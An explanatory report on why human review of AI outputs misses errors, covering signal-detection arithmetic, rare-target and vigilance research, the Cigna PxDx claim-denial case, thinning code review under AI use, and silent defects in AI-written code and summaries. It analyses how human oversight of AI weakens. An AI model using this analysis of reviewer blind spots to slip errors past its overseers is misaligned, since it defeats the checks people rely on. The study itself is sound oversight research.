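# Human Oversight of AI When Errors Are Hidden and Responsibility Is Unclear

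## What a human check on AI output is meant to do

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to check an AI system's outputs and correct or stop the wrong ones. Organisations use it when they give software work that used to need a person's judgement, such as marking exam answers, deciding benefit claims or drafting reports. This reviewer is often a teacher, caseworker or doctor who also has other duties. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, a professor at Monash Business School in Australia, calls the promise that a human will check whatever the AI does "the standard reassurance". The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025) allows teachers in England to use AI for marking but requires them to check that what it generates is accurate. Ofqual (2026), the exams regulator, does not accept AI as the sole means of deciding a student's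 mark.

Definitions of oversight differ in how much they require. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system. Oversight is effective, on this definition, to the extent that harm becomes less likely and less severe. The EDPS treats that aim separately, under "effective" oversight. Under either definition, an organisation can confirm from its staff rota that it has a reviewer without knowing whether there are fewer errors.

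### From output to effect

For example, an AI might mark a student's written answer in a history exam by comparing it with the mark scheme. Its output might be 6 out of 10 with a two-line comment. A reviewer receives this output, either alone or with the answer and the mark scheme, and accepts the 6 or changes it. The mark then counts towards the student's grade and may affect a university's decision on whether to offer a place.

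The errors a reviewer can catch at the second step depend largely on what the reviewer can see. Someone who gets only the mark and the comment can notice that the two conflict, or that the mark is outside the permitted range, but has to read the answer to discover that the 6 should have been an 8. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people cannot reliably catch AI errors by reviewing outputs alone. They write about AI agents, software that carries out tasks of many steps, where part of the difficulty is the number of intermediate actions. A single exam mark is far easier to inspect, but a reviewer still cannot tell from a 6 alone whether the answer deserved it.

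The obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the source every time. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*, guidance from a British awarding body, requires assessors to review every submission in full as well as the AI's output, and acknowledges that this uses up some of the time the AI saved. How much depends on the task. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, a tool is worth using even under full review when checking takes much less work than producing, as when software copies fields out of a form, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Marking an essay seems closer to the second case, because checking a mark properly more or less means marking the essay again. So there is a constant temptation to check against less than the full source, or to have the source open without reading it.

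A reviewer must also be able to correct the errors they notice. Gaube and colleagues divide the reviewer's role into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring works only if the relevant cues are available and the reviewer notices and correctly interprets them. Intervention requires authority, skill and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. The EDPS describes a failure at the stages of deciding and intervening in Poland, where public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisors had formal power to override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An advisor in such an office could therefore notice a wrong classification and not correct it.

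### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Reviewers can take different positions in this sequence. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two of them by what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In the first, usually called "human in the loop", the reviewer must approve each output, so no mark is released until they do. Baum and Laux compare this reviewer to a gate. In the second, called "human on the loop", they compare the reviewer to a switch. The system releases marks by default, and the reviewer monitors it and can step in to stop or alter one.

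Approval gives every output at least one chance of inspection, but the work grows with each output and signing off can become a habit. Mitchell and colleagues report the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Baum and Laux go further and argue that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is not overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view. This is partly a matter of definition, since Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for a corrective role outside the chain that produces the decision. A marker who reads each answer before signing does correct errors. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they warn that whoever has to keep the process moving may lose the critical distance needed to correct it.

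Monitoring takes less time than reviewing every output, but it depends on a signal that shows the reviewer where to look. A safety operator watching warehouse robots on a dashboard can see one stop in the wrong aisle, whereas a wrong exam mark triggers no alert. If marking software sends a teacher only the answers on which it has low confidence, the mistakes it makes with high confidence go out without review.

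An audit comes after the output has taken effect. The reviewer examines logs or a sample. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, for example, tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. An audit can reveal how often the system is wrong and lead someone to fix it, but it does little for a student who has already acted on a wrong answer. Even a perfect auditor who checks one exam script in ten will, on average, leave nine-tenths of the errors uncorrected. Baum and Laux point out that a periodic review held before the outputs take effect still allows correction of each one, so an exam board that withholds all marks until it has reviewed the batch is doing more than auditing.

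People can also intervene before the system starts. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls this steering: the user sets the task, the permissions and the constraints in advance. An exam board, for example, might let the AI mark one-word answers and keep essays for human markers. Steering changes how many errors reach the reviewer, but the reviewer still has to find those that do.

### Four outcomes and three rates

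A review of a single AI output can end in four ways. If the output contains an error, the reviewer either catches it (a hit) or misses it (a miss). If the output is correct, the reviewer either raises a false alarm or accepts it (a correct rejection, because the reviewer correctly rejects the suspicion of an error). These standard names, which Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) also use in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the scheme to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

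Three quantities determine how often each outcome occurs. The error rate, *p*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags or changes.

Suppose an AI has marked 600 exam answers and 5% of the marks are wrong. A reviewer spends 60 seconds on each answer, ten hours in all, and catches 60% of the wrong marks but also flags 10% of the correct ones. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other figures.

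| | AI mark is wrong (30) | AI mark is right (570) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags or changes it (75) | Error caught: 18 | False alarm: 57 |
| Reviewer accepts it (525) | Error missed: 12 | Correct acceptance: 513 |

The 12 missed errors are passed errors, meaning wrong outputs that survive review. Their number is the number of outputs times *p* times (1 − *h*), here 600 × 0.05 × 0.4. The share of flags that are right is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), here 18 out of 75, or 24%, so the AI was right on about three quarters of the marks this reviewer flagged.

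Even though the reviewer wrongly flags only one correct mark in ten, that result occurs because correct marks outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Raising *h* by one percentage point catches 0.3 more errors, while raising *f* by one point adds 5.7 false alarms.

The harm from false alarms depends on how flagged scripts are handled. If a senior marker settles each one correctly, the 57 false alarms only take up time, and the batch goes out with 12 wrong marks instead of 30. If the reviewer's mark replaces the AI's and is wrong in all 57 cases, the batch goes out with 69 wrong marks. The review does net harm if more than 18 of the 57 false alarms lead to wrong marks. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can introduce inaccuracies, and their most demanding standard for effectiveness requires the reviewer to step in on wrong outputs while trusting the system where it works well.

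The exam board never sees this table. It sees only 75 flags and 525 acceptances. Even if a second marker checks the flags and confirms 18 real errors, the board cannot work out *h* from that number. The reviewer could have caught 18 of 30 errors, a detection rate of 60%, and missed 12, or caught 18 of 20, a rate of 90%, and missed 2. To tell these cases apart, the board needs some independent knowledge of which marks were wrong.

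The number of errors that get through depends on volume as well as accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, 1,800 exam answers marked with a 2.5% error rate contain 45 wrong marks, 18 of which get past the reviewer if *h* is unchanged. Checking all 1,800 answers would also take the reviewer thirty hours.

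The table simplifies by treating each mark as either right or wrong. An essay mark can be one point out or five, and two competent examiners may differ by a point without either being mistaken. Parasuraman and colleagues developed a version of the theory for such cases, in which an event can be a hit or a miss to some degree. An exam board that uses the simple version has to decide how large a discrepancy makes a mark wrong, and that decision will affect *p*, *h* and *f*.

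### Complacency, bias and over-reliance

Writers on oversight use three terms, often loosely, for what goes wrong when a reviewer lets an error through. The simplest is over-reliance, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book about AI systems that write software, defines as accepting an incorrect AI output. This definition applies whatever the cause, so all 12 missed errors in the example count as over-reliance, including any that the reviewer missed because they didn't know enough history.

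Automation complacency and automation bias are two possible causes of a missed error. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, typically because attention has gone to other work. Automation bias means relying on the machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Suppose the AI has given 6 to an answer worth 8. A complacent reviewer, with a lesson to prepare and forty more scripts to check, glances at the screen and accepts the mark. A reviewer with automation bias may have the answer open for the full minute, but starts from the 6 and treats it as a reason to think the answer middling. The EDPS remarks that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has, in effect, left the decision automated. A lighter workload could plausibly help the complacent reviewer, but it is less clear that it would help the reviewer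 with automation bias, who was already looking at the answer.

### Three conditions that weaken the check

The example holds *h* at 60%. In practice it can fall, and exam marking may bring together three conditions that could each lower it.

The first is a large workload with few errors, all of them hidden. A hidden error is a wrong output with no visible sign that it is wrong, so the reviewer has to compare hundreds of correct outputs with their sources to find a handful of mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

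Ownership can also be unclear. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, describes accountability as ambiguous once an AI's output goes into a piece of work. If the teacher, the school and the software company each assume that someone else answers for the mark, none of them has much reason to make sure they could defend it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) proposes being able to defend a judgment as the test of ownership in academic peer review.

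Finally, the harm may fall on a third party who neither produced nor reviewed the output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls shallow review the rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. A reviewer who rushes through an exam script saves a minute, and the student is the one harmed if the mark is wrong.

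## Rare errors in a large workload

A reviewer who checks 600 AI marks, 30 of them wrong, spends most of ten hours confirming correct marks. The earlier example assumed that this reviewer still catches 60% of the errors. Psychologists have found two reasons to expect a lower rate. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they detect fewer targets as a long watch goes on. Both effects may apply to this reviewer, but they come from different experiments, and the experiments on rare targets are more like checking a document.

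### Rare targets

In a typical visual search experiment, participants look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target. Prevalence is the share of images that do. When Wolfe and colleagues cut prevalence from 50% to 1% in experiments published in 2005, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters and driving hazards, and in searches of baggage X-rays and mammograms.

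Training does not seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and US airport screeners among the people who show it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* states that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear on 10% of trials or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those figures do not isolate the effect of rarity, since a real tumour or a hidden weapon may be hard to see however often it appears.

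Eye-tracking studies suggest that people miss rare targets in two ways. They often never look directly at the target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it as a distractor. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* attributes these errors, respectively, to giving up the search too early and to requiring more evidence before answering "present".

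Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people each search for a T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with a target on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. On a quarter of the trials, participants then reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. The group with rare targets missed more of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Removing mind wandering from the statistical model of these misses made the fit far worse, but removing prevalence did not. The evidence is limited, however, because each participant in the rare-target group answered the question after only about 35 trials that contained a target, and the researchers measured mind wandering but did not manipulate it.

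An error can also be easier to miss when another kind of error is more common. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which observers searched for specific items and for anything in a broader category at the same time. They missed 23% of the category targets when both kinds were equally common, and 37.5% when the specific items were four times as common. Similarly, a reviewer who mostly corrects addition errors might overlook the occasional answer that the AI misinterpreted.

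### A long watch

Research on long watches began with radar operators in the Second World War, whose performance declined over time. Norman Mackworth had participants watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their performance declined most noticeably after 30 minutes of a two-hour session, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, and later experimenters found a decline within five minutes on some tasks.

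Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of work on it in *The vigilance decrement*. They report that in Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect, so organisations that rely on reminding reviewers to be careful may find that it does not help.

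Psychologists still dispute what declines. An observer who reports fewer targets may have become worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity), may be demanding more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), or may have stopped attending for a while (a lapse). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. False alarms help distinguish the two, because a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while sensitivity held steady.

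A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues found that sensitivity usually did decline. But critics later argued that many participants raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so their false alarm rate has little room to fall and a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it doesn't justify dismissing every finding of lost sensitivity.

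Recent models include lapses as well. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes of an online task. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only anecdotal evidence of reduced sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, also favours changes in criterion and lapse rate as the explanation. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* adds a change in how people guess when they are inattentive. McCarley's *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises the most popular theory, that a long watch depletes mental resources, as vague. The remedy could depend on which account is right, because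 a break might help a reviewer whose attention lapses, but one whose criterion has become stricter may need a reason to expect errors.

### What carries over to text

No participant in these experiments had to read an essay and decide whether it deserved a 6. The closest vigilance task in Klein and Feltmate's review used single words, and participants had to respond when a word named a four-legged animal. Their criterion for responding became stricter over time, so the effect is not limited to lights and tones. But judging a history answer is very different from recognising "horse" as an animal, and experiments with symbols and numbers have given less consistent results than those with simple sights and sounds.

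Another reason to doubt that Mackworth's decrement carries over is that an exam answer stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes the brief signals used in vigilance experiments from a radiologist's image, which remains until the radiologist moves on. Reviewing marks resembles the radiologist's task in this respect, so the prevalence effect seems more likely to apply. Reading half an answer and accepting the mark is the equivalent of giving up a search early.

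The 30% miss rate in visual search can't be used to estimate the miss rate in marking, which could be higher or lower. Anyone who looks straight at a T can tell that it is a T, but someone checking marks may look straight at a wrong one and not notice that it is wrong.

### Why a rational reviewer flags less

A reviewer can miss more errors without any failure of attention. Suppose the reviewer reads an answer and gets an impression of how well the mark fits it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that impression if the mark is wrong, divided by its probability if the mark is right. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of an error, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the odds that this particular mark is wrong. Flagging is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to flag when

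likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The term (1 − *p*)/*p* is the odds that a mark is right before anyone looks at it. It is 19 when 5% of marks are wrong, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. If the consequences of a wrong decision stay the same, the reviewer should therefore demand about five times as much evidence at 1% as at 5%.

The 600-answer example shows how much difference this makes. If the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong marks follow two bell curves of equal width, a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% put the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart and the reviewer's threshold at a likelihood ratio of 2.2. That is the best threshold for someone who considers a miss nearly nine times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows what the same reviewer should do as the AI improves, if their skill and their weighting of the two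 errors stay the same.

| Error rate | Likelihood ratio needed to flag | Detection rate | False alarms | Errors caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 60% | 57 | 18 of 30 | 12 |
| 2% | 5.7 | 36% | 17 | 4.3 of 12 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 11.5 | 21% | 5 | 1.2 of 6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate falls by about two thirds, to 21%, even though the reviewer is as able and attentive as before.

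Real observers shift in the direction the formula predicts. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of rows with a target between 2% and 36%, hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect. Only bursts of trials with common targets and feedback raised detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would. The evidence fits the formula's weighting of errors less well. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for rare targets reduced the effect, but that prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

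The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows *p*. A reviewer who catches 18 of the 30 errors has seen errors in only 3% of marks, and would therefore put the odds of a correct mark at about 32 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. With the stricter threshold that follows, the reviewer catches fewer errors and lowers the estimate of *p* further. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar adjustment in vigilance experiments, where participants start by overestimating how common targets are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. When errors are hidden, nothing stops the estimate from falling below the true rate. An AI's record of past reliability can have the same effect.

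### Does better AI make the check worse?

When errors are rarer, reviewers catch a smaller share of them, both in the experiments and for the rational reviewer. But better AI can still reduce the number of errors that get through and harm students. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, reviewers would miss 35 targets per 1,000 images when half the images contain one (7% of 500), but only 3 when one in a hundred does (30% of 10).

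For the 600 exam answers, the break-even error rate is 2%. At an error rate of 5%, 12 errors get past the reviewer. At 2%, only 12 marks are wrong, so 12 errors get through if the reviewer catches none. Below 2%, fewer errors get through than before, even with no detection at all. Between 2% and 5%, the outcome depends on how far detection falls. At 3%, for instance, 18 marks are wrong, and more than 12 get through only if the reviewer catches fewer than a third of them. In general, the break-even error rate is the old error rate times the share of errors the reviewer used to miss, here 5% × 0.4 = 2%.

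The value of an hour's checking does decline as errors become rarer. The reviewer in the table catches 1.8 errors an hour when 5% of marks are wrong, but takes about eight hours to catch one when 1% are wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who stays as suspicious as before, still catching 60% of errors and wrongly flagging 10% of correct marks, finds about 7 errors and raises 59 false alarms. If the reviewer's mark replaces the AI's, the review does net harm once more than 7 of those 59 changes are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, more than 18 of 57 would have to be wrong.

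Total harm can still rise when the AI improves, because it depends on both the number of errors that get through and the average harm from each, multiplied together. If the school stops reviewing when the error rate falls to 2%, it saves ten hours but lets through as many errors as before, so any increase in volume or in the seriousness of errors leaves students worse off. If it keeps the reviewer in the table, 7.7 errors get through, and volume or seriousness has to grow by more than 56% before total harm exceeds the old level.

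Growth on that scale is easy to imagine. A school that found the AI reliable on class tests might start using it for final exams, where a wrong mark can lose a student their university place. The average error could also become more serious if improvements remove trivial mistakes first, though the experiments above don't show that they do.

### Seconds per item

Holding the detection rate steady also assumes that the reviewer spends the same time on each answer. If the school marks 1,800 answers and still pays for ten hours of review, the reviewer has 20 seconds for each instead of 60, which is too little to read a long answer. *Errors in visual search* finds that misses of clearly visible targets seem almost entirely random, and suggests that only more time and attention may reduce them.

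In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case from health insurance in the United States. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Staff listed the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for particular conditions, and the system turned down claims that did not match the list. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review. At the exam reviewer's pace of one minute per case, the same denials would have taken 5,000 hours.

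One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings.

The figures show how little time the doctors spent, but not how many denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and when a patient pays a bill of a few hundred dollars without appealing, any error goes unrecorded. One patient, himself a physician, pursued an appeal over a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer found it medically necessary.

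PxDx matched codes against a list that people had written, and Cigna had been using it for more than a decade. The case is therefore evidence about human approval of automated outputs at high volume, not about modern AI. People often describe it as an AI case, and NFP, an insurance broker, discussed the lawsuit under the heading of AI use in benefit denials. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

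That complaint is from *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action filed in a federal court in California in July 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, but let part of the case continue. *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff on 12 August 2026, leaving two. When the parties filed *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August, they were still taking depositions and proposed that the plaintiffs file for class certification by 29 October 2026. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, so it has yet to decide whether the denials were lawful. A separate class action over PxDx is pending in Connecticut.

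### Output that grows faster than review

Cigna's doctors worked with a system that had been in place for years. With generative AI, output can also grow quickly while the number of reviewers stays much the same. The number of students limits how many exam scripts need marking, though a school could easily set more practice tests or produce more written feedback. Software development has no such limit. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues usually check before the changes join the main program.

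*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured code output and human review in public code repositories for AI research. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. The share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower where there was. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect a few prolific people. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Some firms are deliberately abandoning human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents that humans must not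 review the code.

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09-fold. To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI use, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold rise, but they regard its exact size as uncertain because developers chose when to start.

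Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. People still reviewed more pull requests in total, but by these figures the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, with their coverage rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

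Human review seems to have decreased across all the company's work, not only for AI-written code. Among pull requests by the same author, in the same month and of similar size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. An analysis cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no difference.

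Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but these results are much weaker evidence that thinner review did no harm. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and their share looked stable only because total output rose faster. The share could also have stayed flat if AI tools had started writing code with fewer errors while reviewers caught a smaller proportion of them, or if automated reviewers had caught errors that people no longer looked for.

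Counting reverts also misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change. Until then, a faulty change that passed review counts as a successful one in the company's figures.

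## Errors that look like correct work

Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss an error if nothing in the output looks suspicious. People's mistakes often come with clues. A student who doesn't understand a formula may also make a mess of the working, and a colleague who rushed a report may leave a sentence unfinished. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, however, tend to write polished text whether or not the content is right.

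*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* includes a case in which an AI summary of a patient's records described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". Either word fits the sentence, so the summary alone doesn't reveal the error. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, another AI summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason for a higher dose of medication. In fact the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Because worsening diabetes is an ordinary reason to raise a dose, the clinician who caught the error had to go back to the full record.

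Some AI errors are also unlike those a human colleague would make. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe an audit of three AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor could hardly do that by accident, so someone used to checking doctors' notes has little reason to look for it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, write that a colleague's reasoning is at least some guide to whether their conclusion is sound, whereas a language model can argue persuasively for a wrong one.

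Fluent writing seems likely to make reviewers more accepting, but there is little evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible and notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### Facts that are missing

When an AI leaves something out, the reviewer has no wrong word or figure to find. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. People leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI had kept important information.

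Suppose a student appeals against a penalty for late coursework, and the school has an AI summarise the twelve-page file. The summary says that the student submitted four days late, had already received one extension and provided no medical evidence. All of this is true, but the summary omits an email on page nine in which the teacher agreed to the later date. A panel member who reads only the summary, however carefully, will not learn of the email and will probably uphold the penalty.

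Suppose reading the file takes 20 minutes and writing the summary takes 5, for a total of 25 minutes without AI. Reading only the AI's summary takes one minute and saves 24. Checking the summary against the file takes 21 minutes in total and saves 4, so a proper check uses up most of the time saved.

Doctors missed most errors in a similar task. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The researchers had deliberately put errors in four of the drafts to test whether the physicians would catch them. Participants sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately, according to Epocrates. Still, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

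Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions at roughly the same rate as other errors. This gives reason to doubt that omissions are especially hard to notice, though four errors are too few to settle the question. The physicians may have checked too little to catch either kind.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what reviewers did before they missed an error. They recruited 44 people with basic Python skills and analysed data from 36, excluding six pilot participants and two with incomplete sessions. Participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated themselves intermediate programmers. Each used an AI coding agent to complete six short tasks, in two rounds of three, for what appears to be a gym's software.

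Each round had three tasks. The agent wrote correct code for one, code with a visible failure for another and code with a silent defect for the third. Participants had to run a set of automatic checks before handing in their work. Code with a visible failure did not pass the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed them but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

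Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks, but average confidence did not.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merged back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
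| Put waiting-list requests in order | Kept a person's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capitals | Left some of them separate | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Work out each member's bill | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation would have learned very little about which code was wrong by asking these reviewers whether they were sure.

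In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often it couldn't have exposed the defect. In the billing task, for instance, the code gives the right answer on the supplied example and on a test with a cancelled charge. To find the defect, someone has to read the code or test a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of these they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

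Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so these figures don't show that participants would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they caught the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, but the recordings can't confirm that. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

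Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results, although practice may explain part of the rise.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test (*p* = 0.046), but the second figure comes from six people, who mostly worked on different tasks from the others. With one more success among the 11, a simple comparison of the counts would not be significant. The counts also total 13 successes out of 35, or 37%, whereas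 the paper reports 40% for all silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14. Before any visible failure, the rate was 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It can justify a larger experiment, but it is too weak to support a rule about how often to warn reviewers.

The 39% figure does not transfer directly to exam marking either. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone checking marks with a 5% error rate. They could also test the code by running it, which nobody can do with an essay. However, one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check a serious one more.

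### The argument from policing

Relins and Birks think the problem extends beyond reviewers' habits. In their preprint on policing, which has not yet been peer reviewed, they argue that human review is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that organisations want to give general-purpose AI.

Narrow AI is built for a single task, such as estimating how likely someone is to reoffend. The system produces a score with a known error rate. An officer then adds information the system doesn't have and decides whether the score makes sense in context, without having to redo the calculation.

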